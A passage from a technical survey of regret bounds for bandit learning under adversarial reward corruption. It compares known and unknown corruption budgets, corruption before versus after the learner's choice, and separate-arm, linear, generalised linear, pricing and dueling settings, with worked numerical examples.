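With two arms, the forced loss is C/2 in both columns, so a learner that knows the budget loses little more when the adversary sees its choice. The difference is much larger with many arms. At a corruption rate of 1%, an adversary that moves first can hide a gap of 0.01 for the whole horizon. If it sees the choice and there are 100 arms, it can hide an arm whose reward is always 1 among 99 arms whose reward is always 0.

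Only a randomised learner can achieve the upper bound of order C. If the learner is deterministic, an adversary that moves first can predict each pick and carry out the KC attack with the same amount of corruption. Elimination with widened intervals is deterministic, so it can lose order KC whether the adversary moves before or after the learner.

This separation is for a known corruption budget C. The widened intervals are computed from C, although Tsallis-INF does not require it as an input. When C is unknown, regret under the two orders of play differs by much more than a factor of K.

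### When the true rewards are adversarial too

Yang and colleagues drop the assumption that true rewards follow fixed distributions. An adversary sets every arm's reward for every round in advance, in any pattern. A separate attacker with budget C then sees which arm the learner picks each round and can alter that arm's reward. In their routing example, the delays on the network's links change unpredictably even without the attack.

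If the adversary corrupted the rewards before the learner chose an arm, little would change in this problem. The corrupted rewards would be another arbitrary sequence, on which Exp3 has regret of order √(KT log K), and measuring regret with the clean rewards instead would add at most 2C. When the adversary sees the choice first, the corruption depends on which arm the learner drew, so no sequence of rewards set beforehand can reproduce it.

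Yang and colleagues first consider learners that do not allow for an attacker and whose regret is of order √T on every two-armed problem. Arm 1 succeeds with probability ½ and arm 2 with probability ½ + Δ. Whenever the learner picks arm 2, the attacker lowers its success rate to ½ − Δ. The feedback then matches an ordinary problem in which arm 2 is worse by Δ, so the learner's regret guarantee limits it to about √T/Δ picks of that arm. Each of these picks uses 2Δ of the attacker's budget on average, so the attack uses about 2√T in total, regardless of Δ.

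With a million rounds, a gap of 0.1 and a regret guarantee of exactly √T = 1,000, the learner picks arm 2 at most 10,000 times on average. The attacker's corruption totals about 2,000, or 0.2% of the horizon, and the learner loses 0.1 in each of the other 990,000 rounds, or 99,000 in total. The theorem in the paper is slightly weaker. For any small constant a below 1/8, a corruption budget of order T^(1/2+2a) forces regret of order T^(1−a) with high probability. The proof counts every pick of arm 2 as a full unit of corruption. The result also holds for ordinary bandit problems because the two arms have fixed distributions.

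A learner that knows the budget can do much better. Yang and colleagues announce a lower bound for such learners in their abstract. A published conference review of the paper gives this bound as order √T + C, but the final paper contains no theorem for it. Fixed distributions are a special case of arbitrary rewards, so the results for them imply the stronger bound that every learner has regret of at least order √(KT) + KC on some problem.

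Their algorithm, ExpRb, attains this up to logarithms, with regret of order

√(KT log K) + KC log T.

It is Exp3 with a bonus that offsets possible corruption. Exp3 estimates the reward of the picked arm as x/p, where x is the observed reward and p the probability of the pick. ExpRb uses (x + b)/p. The bonus b is positive only if p is below a stored value q, which starts at 1 for each arm and follows its pick probability down:

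b = min{C · (1 − p/q), 1}.

After such a pick, ExpRb lowers q to p, or by a fraction 1/C if that is the smaller reduction.

Suppose C = 100, an arm's pick probability falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and q starts at 0.1. The first pick at the new probability gets the full bonus of 1, and q falls by 1% to 0.099. It takes about 69 picks for q to reach 0.05, and nearly all of them get the full bonus. The bonus then stops until the probability falls further.

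This schedule makes the bonuses large enough to offset any attack. If q has fallen to 0.05, the attacker can have lowered the arm's estimated total by at most about C/0.05, or 2,000. The bonuses, each divided by p, also add up to about C/q, so the attacker cannot make ExpRb underestimate an arm. The bonuses add only moderately to the regret because, before the division by p, they sum to only about C · log(1/q) per arm. ExpRb makes a small share of its picks uniformly at random, which keeps q from falling too far and limits the logarithm to order log T for moderate K. Summing over K arms gives the term KC log T.

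The bound uses Yang and colleagues' mixed regret measure, and converting it to clean rewards adds at most C, which the KC term already covers. In their simulations, the attacker erases the reward of the one good arm whenever the learner picks it, as in the proof of the KC bound. Exp3 performs much worse once the budget reaches about √T, while ExpRb tolerates larger budgets. But ExpRb's guarantee requires a correct upper limit on C, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether a learner needs to know the budget or only that there is an attacker.

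## What does good performance on clean feedback cost when feedback is corrupted?

Widened confidence intervals and the bonuses of ExpRb protect a learner only if it knows a limit on the corruption budget. Without a known limit, the learner has to decide how often to retry arms that look bad. Most retries are wasted when feedback is clean, so a learner with low regret on clean feedback makes few of them. If the learner has settled on the wrong arm, an adversary can hide the mistake by falsifying only those few retries, since no other observation would reveal it. How much this increases regret depends on whether the adversary sees which arm the learner chose before corrupting the feedback.

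### Corruption after the choice: a budget of 2R is enough

Suppose a learner that doesn't know C has regret at most R over T rounds when its feedback is not corrupted. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proves that an adversary who sees each choice can then force regret proportional to T with a budget of 2R. Yang and colleagues use the same attack against learners with regret of order √T, but this result holds for any R up to T/16 and needs only two arms with fixed rewards.

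| | Arm 1 pays | Arm 2 pays | Better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance A, clean | 1/4 | 1/8 | arm 1 |
| Instance B, corrupted | 1/4 | 3/8 | arm 2 |

In instance A, the learner can pick arm 2 at most 8R times without losing more than R. In instance B, the adversary lowers the reward of arm 2 to 1/8 each time the learner picks it. The learner therefore behaves as in instance A and picks arm 2 at most 8R times, so the attack uses at most 8R · ¼ = 2R of the adversary's budget. The learner loses 1/8 in each of the remaining rounds, or at least T/8 − R in total. With R = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, an adversary with a budget of 2,000 can force a loss of at least 124,000.

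The published proof describes each arm by a list of features and gives arm 2 different features in the two instances, which a learner could notice. We can repair the proof by keeping the features the same and changing the unknown parameter that converts them into rewards. The problem does not arise for separate arms.

The argument requires the learner to behave the same way in both instances, but a learner that is told the budget can behave differently. One such learner runs elimination with intervals widened to withstand C = 2,000 and sets the failure probability to K/T, as Wang and colleagues do. Its rule gives the following losses on the two instances.

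| Learner | Instance A, clean | Instance B, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Loses at most 1,000 on clean feedback | at most 1,000 | at least 124,000 |
| Elimination set for C = 2,000 | 6,400 | 8,800 |

Because it guards against corruption, the cautious learner picks the worse arm about 51,000 times in instance A before dropping it, even though the feedback is clean.

Learners that do better on clean feedback can be misled with fewer false reports. Suppose one restaurant satisfies 50% of its guests and another 60%, and a rival falsifies enough reviews of the better one to make its rate look like 40%. A learner that just attains the logarithmic lower bound picks a restaurant that looks this poor about ln T/0.0201 times in T rounds, or about 690 times in a million. The rival must falsify 0.2 reviews per pick, so with only about 137 false reviews on average, it leaves about 99,900 fewer guests satisfied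 than if the learner had always picked the better restaurant.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that see information about the arms before each choice. Wang and colleagues adapt one of its lower bounds to separate arms, showing that if a learner has regret R on clean feedback, a corruption budget of order R can make its regret proportional to T. Therefore, no learner can guarantee regret of at most a power of log T plus a power of C without knowing C. Such a learner would have regret of at most a power of log T on clean feedback, so a budget of that order could make its regret proportional to T, far above the guarantee.

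The adversary needs even less corruption when there are many arms. Suppose that in instance A, arm 1 has mean reward 1/4 and the other K − 1 arms have mean reward 1/8. Then there is at least one other arm that the learner picks at most 8R/(K − 1) times on average. If that arm is actually the best, the attack uses at most 2R/(K − 1) corruption on average, which is about 220 for ten arms and R = 1,000.

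### Trading clean performance for tolerance

Wang and colleagues turn the lower bound into a restriction on exponents. Suppose a learner guarantees regret of order T^α + C^β for every C, without knowing C. With no corruption, this is T^α, so a budget of order T^α can force a loss of order T. At that budget the guarantee equals T^α + T^(αβ), which reaches T only if

β ≥ 1/α.

If the guarantee is instead a product, T^α · C^β, the same substitution gives α + αβ ≥ 1, or

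β ≥ 1/α − 1.

The minimax lower bound without corruption rules out regret of order T^α on clean feedback for α < ½. At α = ½, a regret bound that adds a corruption term to √T must include a term of at least order C², and a bound that multiplies √T by a corruption factor must be at least of order C√T.

Their algorithm PE-WR attains the sum with α = ½, and its regret is of order √(KT) + KC² up to logarithms. It eliminates arms in phases that double in length, and widens its confidence intervals to allow for an assumed corruption budget that eventually halves from phase to phase. Once the assumed budget falls below C, the adversary may be able to make PE-WR discard the best arm. But in a phase of length L, the adversary can shift an arm's average by at most CK/L, so PE-WR keeps some arm that is worse than the best by at most about 2CK/L. Only about C · L rounds remain by then, so the extra loss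 is at most of order KC².

For the product form, Wang and colleagues run copies of elimination with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and use another bandit algorithm to choose which copy to follow. The pseudo-regret is of order KC√T or √(KC) · T^(2/3), up to logarithms, depending on that algorithm. Both bounds match the restriction on exponents, with α = ½ and α = 2/3, but KC√T is never better than PE-WR's bound in its dependence on T and C.

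A simpler learner does at least as well as all of these, up to constants and logarithms. It fixes an assumed budget B and runs the known-budget version of elimination, whose regret is of order √(KT) + KB for every actual budget C up to B. With B = √(T/K), this is of order √(KT). For any larger C, neither guarantee is informative, since the KC² term in PE-WR's bound exceeds T. Similarly, B = T^(2/3)/K covers every C for which the product bound √(KC) · T^(2/3) is below T. The table gives the guarantees for a million rounds and a small number of arms, without constants, logarithms or factors of K.

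| Actual budget C | Assume B = 1,000 | Assume B = 10,000 | PE-WR: √T + C² | √C · T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 2,000 | 11,000 | 1,900 | 54,800 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 11,000 | 251,000 | 223,600 |
| 5,000 | none | 11,000 | none | 707,100 |

The choice of B determines how much regret the learner incurs on clean feedback. If we allow regret R on clean feedback, the learner can withstand a corruption budget of about R/K, and the attack on the least-picked arm shows that it cannot withstand much more. He et al. use a single algorithm for known and unknown budgets, setting one of its parameters to suit each case.

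*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* also gives an algorithm whose regret bound has a C² term, and leaves open how far that term is avoidable for budgets between T^(1/4) and √T. A learner that assumes a fixed budget B avoids the term in that range, up to logarithmic factors, but choosing B requires knowing T. Learners that don't know T and keep their clean loss below √t after every round t can't avoid the C² term, because the attack also works on the first t rounds alone. With a budget of 200, the adversary can control the first 10,000 rounds, in which such a learner can lose at most 100 on clean feedback. Under the attack, it loses at least 10,000/8 − 100 = 1,150.

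### Corruption before the choice: slow to notice a recovery

An adversary that moves before the learner can't corrupt an arm only when the learner retries it, so it has to corrupt the arm in every round. Its budget soon runs out, and every later retry gives uncorrupted feedback. But a learner that rarely retries the arm can still take a long time to notice the change. Lykouris and colleagues adapt an argument by Auer and Chiang to show that this delay can cause regret of order C even when regret is measured on the corrupted rewards, where making the arms look equal would do no harm.

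Their theorem applies to learners whose pseudo-regret is at most c log T/Δ on every clean instance with two arms, for some constant c. For any exponents 0 < p < q < 1, there is a budget C between T^p and T^q with which the adversary can force corrupted-reward regret of order C. The attack succeeds with a probability that does not shrink as T grows.

The proof starts from a clean instance in which arm 1 succeeds with probability ½ − Δ and arm 2 with probability ½, for a fixed Δ of at most 1/6. The learner picks arm 1 at most c log T/Δ² times on average. The rounds between T^p and T^q can be divided into about (q − p) log T/log 3 intervals, each running from some round S to round 3S. The bound on picks and the number of intervals both grow in proportion to log T, so at least one interval contains, on average, at most n picks of arm 1, where n does not depend on T.

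The adversary builds its attack around this interval. In the corrupted instance, arm 1 is the better arm, with a true success rate of ½ + Δ. The adversary lowers the observed rate to ½ − Δ for the first S rounds and then stops. This changes at most a third of the rewards on average, so a budget of C = S is more than enough.

Up to round S, the learner's feedback has the same distribution as in the clean instance. After that, only picks of arm 1 can reveal the change. In the clean instance, the learner makes at most 2n such picks during the interval with probability at least ½, because a count exceeds twice its average at most half the time. A change of measure, which compares the probabilities of the same reward sequence in both instances, carries this over to the corrupted instance. With Δ = 1/6, a failure of arm 1 is half as likely in the corrupted instance (½ − Δ instead of ½ + Δ), and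 a success is twice as likely. Any sequence of 2n rewards is therefore at least 2^(−2n) times as likely in the corrupted instance, and the learner responds to it in the same way. So with probability at least ½ · 2^(−2n), the learner in the corrupted instance picks arm 1 at most 2n times and stays with arm 2 for nearly the whole interval.

For S = 10,000 and Δ = 1/6, a learner that stays with arm 2 has the following corrupted-reward regret against arm 1.

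| Rounds | Observed success rate of arm 1 | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 1/3 | −1,667 |
| 10,001 to 30,000 | 2/3 | +3,333 |
| Total | | +1,667 |

The learner first gains by avoiding the corrupted arm, so each interval must be longer than the period before it. This is why the proof triples the interval length each time. In the remaining rounds, arm 1 is the better arm again, and with high probability the learner beats it by at most about log T.

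The guaranteed probability is constant in T but can be extremely small. A learner that just attains the logarithmic lower bound picks arm 1 about 19 times per interval, which gives a probability of about one in a trillion. That calculation assumes every retry fails. In a typical clean run, a third of the retries succeed, and the ratio for such a sequence is 2^(−19/3), or about 1%. The real risk for a good learner is probably closer to 1%.

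Lykouris and colleagues extend the result to learners whose clean regret is of order (log T)^(1+a)/Δ with a < 1. The quiet interval then contains up to order (log T)^a retries, so the probability of missing the change shrinks, but more slowly than any power of T. If negative regret in a run is counted as zero, the average regret is still at least T^(p−δ) for any δ > 0 and large enough T. The argument fails when clean regret is of order log² T, because the probability can then fall as fast as a power of T.

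### Why bounds of order √C do not contradict this

Tsallis-INF has logarithmic regret on clean feedback, and its corrupted-reward pseudo-regret grows only as √C. This is compatible with a lower bound of order C for all learners with logarithmic regret on clean feedback, because pseudo-regret averages over runs, while the lower bound concerns individual bad runs. In the example, a learner could detect the change immediately in 99% of runs and only at round 30,000 in the other 1%.

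| | Notices at once | Notices at round 30,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 99% | 1% | |
| Corrupted-reward regret | −1,667 | +1,667 | −1,633 |
| Clean-reward regret | 1,667 | 5,000 | 1,700 |

In most runs the learner gains 1,667 on arm 1 during the attack and loses almost nothing afterwards. These gains far outweigh the losses in the bad runs, so a bound on average regret can be much smaller than C. When regret is measured in clean rewards, the learner gains nothing from the attack, and average regret is of order C.

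Here the cancellation affects expected regret as much as pseudo-regret. Arm 1 has the highest total reward in nearly every run, so fixing the comparison arm before or after averaging makes almost no difference. To rule out the bad runs, a bound has to hold with high probability or ignore negative values. BARBAR has a high-probability guarantee with a corruption term of order KC.

Simulations in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* show that average regret can hide bad runs, even when regret is measured in clean rewards. They use 50 arms described by five features, 40,000 rounds and an attacker who sees each choice and has a budget of 150. The robust elimination algorithm doesn't know this budget, and the attack on it starts only when its assumed budget has fallen below 150. By the end, its average regret over ten runs was similar to that of LinUCB and Thompson sampling,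 two standard algorithms with no special protection against attacks. But in the worst two runs, the standard algorithms' regret was still growing linearly, while the robust algorithm's had levelled off. A set of 40 runs gave similar results.

### Not knowing the budget when setting prices

Recent work on pricing shows that not knowing C can increase regret even when the adversary moves first. In each round, a seller posts a price p, and a buyer accepts if p is no higher than a fixed valuation v, which the seller does not know. The seller sees only whether a sale occurred, and an adversary can falsify this feedback in up to C rounds. The seller's regret in a round is v − p if p ≤ v, and v if the price is too high and the sale is lost.

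On clean feedback, a seller's best possible regret is of order log log T. *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that no seller can achieve C + log log T under corruption, so here too the best clean performance is incompatible with robustness. The paper's algorithm achieves order C + log T if the seller knows C and order C + log² T if not. It uses binary search to narrow the valuation to an interval of length at most 1/T, then mostly posts the lower end as the price. If the seller does not know C, it also occasionally posts the upper end, with a probability that falls over time. A sale at the upper end reveals that the interval is too low, but if the interval is correct, testing the upper end loses a sale.

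Castiglioni and Stradi (2026), in *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing*, extend the algorithm to valuations that depend on d features of each sale. They also prove that the extra logarithm is unavoidable, even when the valuation never changes. A seller who does not know C cannot guarantee, for every C and with probability at least 1 − 1/T, regret of order C plus a term that grows more slowly than log² T.

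The proof again uses two instances, a clean one with valuation ½ and a corrupted one with valuation 1. The learner can distinguish them only by posting a price above ½, which loses ½ each time in the clean instance.

1. Suppose the seller's clean regret is at most a small multiple of log² T. Then the number of prices above ½ is also at most a small multiple of log² T.
2. Divide the horizon into order log T intervals, each ending M times as late as it starts, for a fixed number M. With probability close to ½ or more, one particular interval contains at most a small multiple of log T high prices.
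3. Let s be the number of rounds before this interval. In the corrupted instance, the adversary attacks all s of them and another s rounds chosen at random within the interval, for a budget of C = 2s. In an attacked round, it reports a sale only if the price is at most ½.
4. If the random attacks happen to cover every high price in the interval, the seller sees exactly what it would see at a valuation of ½. Each high price has a chance of at least 1/(2M) of being covered, given that the previous ones were, so all of them are covered with probability at least 1/√T.
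5. The seller then posts low prices for nearly the whole interval and loses at least ½ each time. The interval has (M − 1)s rounds, so a large enough M makes the loss exceed any fixed multiple of C.

The seller would need order log T tests in each of order log T intervals to bring the risk down to 1/T, which gives the log² T. The separation is asymptotic, and the constants are tiny. If the guarantee allows a loss of C plus an extra term, the proof requires M = 9 and rules out an extra term of about 0.005 log² T, which is less than the value of one sale over a million rounds.

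The algorithms for unknown C also require the adversary to decide whether to attack before it sees the price. If it saw the price first, the argument for two arms would apply. When the valuation is ½, a seller with clean regret R posts a price above ½ in at most 2R rounds. When the valuation is 1, an adversary that sees each price could make the valuation look like ½ by falsifying the feedback in only those rounds, and the seller would lose at least ½ in every other round.

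The lower bound for pricing seems to also hold for two noisy arms with a fixed gap when the adversary moves first. If a learner's clean regret grows more slowly than log² T, some interval contains fewer than order log T retries of the arm that looks worse, and the chance that all of them give misleading rewards exceeds 1/T. Making the interval long enough then raises the loss above any fixed multiple of C. BARBAR's guarantee is consistent with this, since it contains two factors of log T when the failure probability is 1/T. Tsallis-INF's bound contains only one, but it holds only on average over runs.

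## How do the bounds change when arms share features or feedback is a comparison?

With separate arms, a review of one restaurant gives no information about any other. A platform with thousands of restaurants would usually describe each one by features such as price, distance and cuisine. A linear bandit models this by giving every arm a known list of d numbers, a = (a₁, …, a_d), and setting its mean reward to a weighted sum,

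a·θ = a₁θ₁ + … + a_dθ_d,

with weights θ that the learner does not know. The learner has only d weights to estimate, however many arms there are. Without corruption, the minimax regret is of order d√T, or √(dT log K) up to further logarithms if there are K arms and K is not too large.

Sharing features also spreads the effects of corruption. A false review of a cheap Thai restaurant shifts the estimated weights for price and cuisine, which changes the estimates for every cheap restaurant and every Thai one. Separate arms are the special case where d = K and each arm has its own feature.

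### A factor of √d or a factor of d

Liu, Tajdini and colleagues, in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024), established the minimax clean-reward regret for both orders of play, up to logarithms, when the learner knows the budget:

- d√T + √d · C for corruption before the choice, where C adds up the largest change to any arm in each round;
- d√T + dC for corruption after the choice, where C adds up the changes to the picked arms alone.

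The difference between an adversary that moves before the learner picks an arm and one that moves after can also be described as a difference in how corruption is counted. An adversary that sees the pick could decide beforehand what it would do to each arm, then carry out the plan for the arm the learner picks. Both adversaries can therefore move first, as long as the second one's corruption is counted only on the picked arm.

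The lower bound of order dC follows from the existing construction for separate arms. When d arms each have their own feature, the problem is the same as one with d separate arms, so the attack that forces regret of order KC applies with K = d.

The term √d · C comes from a different instance, which Liu and colleagues take from Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz. It has 3T arms, all of length 1, pointing in nearly perpendicular directions. The product of any two is at most

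r = √(8 ln(3T)/(d − 1)).

One arm k, chosen at random, is the best. The weight vector points in the direction of arm k's features and has length ε/r, so arm k has reward ε/r and every other arm has a reward between −ε and ε. The adversary leaves arm k's rewards unchanged and sets all the others to 0, which requires a corruption of at most ε per round. Without corruption, the learner could have used these small rewards to find arm k. With them set to 0, it has to try arms one at a time, and T tries among 3T arms find arm k with probability at most one third.

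On average, the learner spends at least five sixths of the rounds on other arms and loses at least ε/r − ε in each. The total corruption is at most C = εT, so the loss is at least

(5/6) · (1/r − 1) · C.

Since 1/r is of order √(d/log T), this is of order √d · C up to a logarithmic factor. That factor matters in practice. With a million rounds, 1/r exceeds 1 only if there are more than about 120 features. With 10,000 features over the same number of rounds, √d is 100 but the forced loss is only about 6.8C.

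### Why random picks save a factor of √d

The matching algorithm of Liu and colleagues eliminates arms in phases that double in length. In a phase of m rounds, it draws every pick from a fixed distribution p over the remaining arms and then estimates the weights by least squares. One unit of corruption on a pick of arm a shifts the estimated reward of arm b by |I(a, b)|/m, where

I(a, b) = bᵀG⁻¹a and G = Σₐ p(a) aaᵀ.

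The algorithm chooses p so that bᵀG⁻¹b is at most d for every remaining arm b. Then no single influence I(a, b) exceeds d, and the average of I(a, b)² over the random picks is at most d, so the average size of the influence is at most √d. An adversary that sees the pick can wait for an arm with a large influence and shift an estimate by up to d/m per unit of corruption. If it must act before the pick, its expected shift depends on the average influence and is at most √d/m per unit.

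Suppose the arms are all combinations of 100 yes/no features, coded as +1 and −1. If the learner picks arms uniformly, the influence of one arm on another is the number of features on which they agree minus the number on which they differ. This is 100 for an arm on itself, but its average absolute value for a random pair is about 8.

After a phase of m rounds, corruption shifts the estimates by at most about √d · C/m, so no surviving arm is worse than the best by much more than this. The next phase has 2m rounds and therefore adds regret of order √d · C. Over order log T phases, the total is of order √d · C log T.

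Earlier elimination algorithms used the same kind of distribution, but only to set how many times to pick each arm. If the learner makes those picks in a predictable order, an adversary that acts before each pick can still predict which arm it will be. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner can suffer regret of order dC.

For corruption after the choice, He and colleagues had already reached order dC in 2022 by giving some observations less weight. Let u be the learner's uncertainty about the arm it has just picked. The observation gets the weight

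w = min{1, α/u}.

The weight limits how far one unit of corruption can move the estimate, which could otherwise be a long way when the reward comes from an unfamiliar direction. The whole corruption budget C adds about αC to the radius of the confidence region, which is of order √d without corruption. Setting α = √d/C keeps the radius of order √d, but learning is slower in the rounds with reduced weight. In those rounds the uncertainty u equals wu²/α, where w is the weight. The sum of wu² over all rounds is at most of order d log T, so the uncertainties add up to about d/α = √d · C, ignoring the logarithm. Multiplying by the radius gives regret of about dC from these rounds.

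This method also works when the available arms change from round to round, as when different restaurants are open each evening. For that problem, Liu and colleagues leave open how much regret corruption adds when it is set before the learner chooses an arm. The best lower bound they cite has a term of √d · C, and the best upper bound has a term of dC.

Liu and colleagues cite a general reduction for the fixed-arm problem showing that, if the adversary moves before the learner, not knowing the corruption budget C worsens the regret bound by only a logarithmic factor. If the adversary sees the learner's choice first, the two-arm argument for unknown budgets rules out any regret bound that is linear in C for all budgets at once.

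### Weights that change every round

In an adversarial linear bandit, an adversary chooses new weights every round, and the learner competes with the best fixed arm in hindsight. When arms are separate, corruption applied before the learner chooses an arm adds little to an adversarial problem, because the corrupted rewards are just another arbitrary sequence. But when arms share features, corruption can produce rewards that no set of weights would, and algorithms for adversarial weights rely on the rewards being linear.

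Liu and colleagues obtained regret of order d√T + √d · C for corruption before the choice, the same as for fixed weights. For corruption after the choice, they obtained only √(d³T) + dC and asked whether d√T + dC was possible. Di and Gu showed in October 2026 that it is. With 25 features and a million rounds, their result lowers the first term from 125,000 to 25,000, before constants and logarithms.

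As with Exp3, the usual estimate causes difficulty because it divides by the probability of the pick. Di and Gu's algorithm, CRW-FTRL, instead assigns each arm a radius that controls how sensitive its reward estimate is to corruption. The radius never shrinks, and a bonus tied to it offsets both the possible corruption and the sampling error. Similar bonuses protect ExpRb when arms are separate, but CRW-FTRL's radii also account for the information that feedback on one arm gives about the others.

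The lower bound is Ω(d√T + dC). The first term is the classical bound without corruption, and the second again comes from d arms with separate features. For K arms, the new upper bound is √(dT log K) + dC up to logarithms. Di and Gu extend it to a continuous set of arms by replacing the set with a fine grid. The number of grid points is exponential in d, so log K is roughly proportional to d, and the upper bound matches the lower bound up to logarithms. Whether an efficient algorithm can attain this regret is still open.

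| Problem | Corruption before the choice | Corruption after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| K separate arms | √(KT) + C | √(KT) + KC |
| Linear, fixed weights | d√T + √d · C | d√T + dC |
| Linear, adversarial weights | d√T + √d · C | d√T + dC |
| Linear, fixed weights, changing arms | d√T + between √d · C and dC | d√T + dC |

The table gives minimax bounds on regret measured with clean rewards, omitting logarithmic factors. When regret is measured with corrupted rewards instead, the gap matters, as in the linear instances of Zhao and Tan.

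### Model errors that grow with the gap

Real rewards are rarely an exact weighted sum of features. If the true mean of arm a is f(a) and the best linear model predicts a·θ, the error has the same effect as an adversary that adds f(a) − a·θ to the reward whenever the learner picks a. A constant error ε in each of T rounds would amount to a corruption budget of εT, and the regret would grow in proportion to T.

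Liu and colleagues study a milder case, gap-dependent misspecification, in which the model may be poor for bad arms but has to be accurate for good ones:

|f(a) − a·θ| ≤ ρ · Δ(a).

A platform might have modelled its popular restaurants carefully and the unpopular ones hardly at all. Each pick then contributes at most ρΔ(a) of corruption and Δ(a) of regret, so the total corruption is at most ρ times the regret R. If a robust algorithm loses at most A√T + BC, where A and B do not depend on C, then apart from small corrections

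R ≤ A√T + BρR, and hence R ≤ A√T/(1 − Bρ).

When Bρ ≤ ½, the model error at most doubles the regret. The algorithm needs a budget as input, but the budget depends on R. Liu and colleagues solve the inequality first and use the solution as the budget. They then show that the actual corruption cannot exceed this budget, because by the time it did, the regret would already have to be larger than the algorithm allows.

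The argument needs the count that covers only picked arms, because under the other count a bad arm would add its full error in every round, even after the learner had stopped picking it. With the picked-arm count, the factor B is of order d log T instead of √d, and the model error can be at most about 1/(d log T) of the gap. The same reduction works for linear Markov decision processes, in which actions also change the state of the environment. Liu and colleagues say it gives the first guarantee for these processes under this kind of error.

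An algorithm designed for the purpose tolerates larger errors, up to ρ = 1/(64√d). It eliminates arms in phases, and the largest gap among the remaining arms halves with each phase. The largest possible model error also halves, so the errors stay small compared with the gaps the algorithm still has to detect.

The instance with 3T nearly perpendicular arms shows that the dependence on d is correct up to a logarithmic factor. If model error, rather than an adversary, sets the other arms' true rewards to 0, each of them has a gap of ε/r and an error of at most ε, so ρ = r is enough to cause regret proportional to T. This disproves an earlier conjecture that a fixed ρ would be harmless in any dimension. The constants leave a wide range undecided. With 10,000 features and a million rounds, errors of 11% of the gap can make learning impossible, while the guarantee covers errors only up to 0.016%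 of the gap.

### When rewards follow a curve

Click rates must stay between 0 and 1, but a weighted sum can take any value. A generalised linear bandit therefore passes the sum through an increasing curve μ, called the link function, so that the mean reward is μ(a·θ). A common choice is the logistic curve, μ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is steepest at a success rate of one half and nearly flat near 0 and 1. The quantity

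κ = 1/(smallest slope of μ over all permitted arms and weights)

measures how flat the curve can get. The slope of the logistic curve at a success rate p is p(1 − p), so κ is about 4 if all rates are near one half and 101 if they can fall to 1%.

*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* proves that an adversary who sees the learner's choice can force any learner in this model to incur regret of order dC. The proof must account for random rewards, which make the amount of corruption the adversary uses vary from run to run.

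1. Take d instances with the same d arms. In instance k, arm k is the best by a gap of Δ = dC/(4T), and the others are equally good.
2. Whenever the learner picks the best arm, the adversary replaces its reward with one that has the distribution of an inferior arm. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂ = p₁ − Δ, it keeps a success with probability p₂/p₁ and erases it otherwise. This costs Δ on average. For other reward distributions, it moves each reward to the same percentile of the lower distribution, which also costs Δ.
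3. All arms now look the same. If chance selects the instance, the learner picks the best arm in 1/d of the rounds on average, so the expected corruption is TΔ/d = C/4.
4. A total that averages C/4 exceeds C with probability at most ¼. The adversary stops before that happens, which reduces the expected loss by at most TΔ/4.
5. The expected loss is therefore at least TΔ(1 − 1/d − ¼), which is at least TΔ/4 = dC/16.

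With ten features, a budget of 1,000 and a million rounds, the gap is 0.0025 and the loss at least 1,625.

The paper's algorithm, HCW-GLB-OMD, extends the weights of He and colleagues to nonlinear rewards. The corruption term in its regret bound is of order dκC, which is κ times the lower bound.

### How a few erased successes conceal a large loss

To test whether the factor κ is necessary, the paper builds an instance with two arms, one that succeeds with probability ½ and one that succeeds with a small probability p. The adversary erases every success of the worse arm. Each pick of that arm uses p units of corruption on average and adds ½ − p to the regret. Over C/(4p) such picks, the adversary erases C/4 successes on average and the regret is about C/(8p), which is of order κC.

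Making an already bad arm look worse works as an attack because HCW-GLB-OMD picks the arm with the highest mean still consistent with its data. A run of failures pushes the arm's estimate down to the flat part of the curve. The algorithm measures information by the slope there, so each further failure adds almost no information, and the confidence region continues to include weights for which the arm would satisfy more than half its guests. Occasional successes would have kept the estimate on a steeper part of the curve.

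The table compares this with Successive Elimination, which uses widened intervals and ignores features. It assumes C = 100 and a million rounds. For elimination, it also assumes a failure probability of K/T and no sampling noise. The losses for HCW-GLB-OMD occur with probability at least ¾.

| Success rate of the bad arm | κ | Successes erased, on average | Loss of HCW-GLB-OMD, at least | Loss of elimination, about |
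|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 25 | 225 | 500 |
| 1% | 101 | 25 | 1,225 | 540 |
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 25 | 12,475 | 550 |

Erasing the same 25 successes hides from HCW-GLB-OMD a loss that grows without limit as the bad arm gets worse. Elimination drops the arm after about 1,100 picks in every row, because a budget of 100 cannot make an arm with a success rate of one half fail that many times in a row. The bound of order κC is therefore specific to HCW-GLB-OMD, and the instance is easy for elimination. The paper leaves open whether any learner can achieve order dC, up to logarithms, on all generalised linear problems.

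### When the learner sees only a comparison

People often find it easier to compare two options than to rate either one. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms per round and sees only which one wins. In the usual model with features, arm a beats arm b with probability μ((a − b)·θ), so the feedback is the same as in a generalised linear bandit whose arms are the differences a − b. The adversary corrupts a round by reversing the reported preference, and C is the number of reversals.

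The argument for erasing rewards carries over. Suppose one of K restaurants wins 60% of its comparisons with any other, and the others are evenly matched. Each round costs the learner the average gap of its two picks, measured in winning probability, so the gap here is Δ = 0.1. Whenever the best restaurant is in a comparison with another, the adversary reverses one in six of its wins. That takes Δ reversals on average and makes every comparison look like a fair coin flip. If chance selects the best restaurant, it appears in at most 2/K of the comparisons on average, and a budget that only has to hold on average lasts KC/(2Δ) rounds. The learner loses Δ(1 − 1/K) per round, for a total of

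(K − 1) · C/2.

With ten restaurants and C = 100, the attack lasts 5,000 rounds and the loss is 450. A strict budget changes only the constant factor. If each of d arms has its own feature, this example gives a lower bound of order dC for dueling bandits with features, the same order as for direct rewards. If the adversary had to choose its reversals before seeing the pair, it would use budget in every round and could force a loss of only order C in this example.

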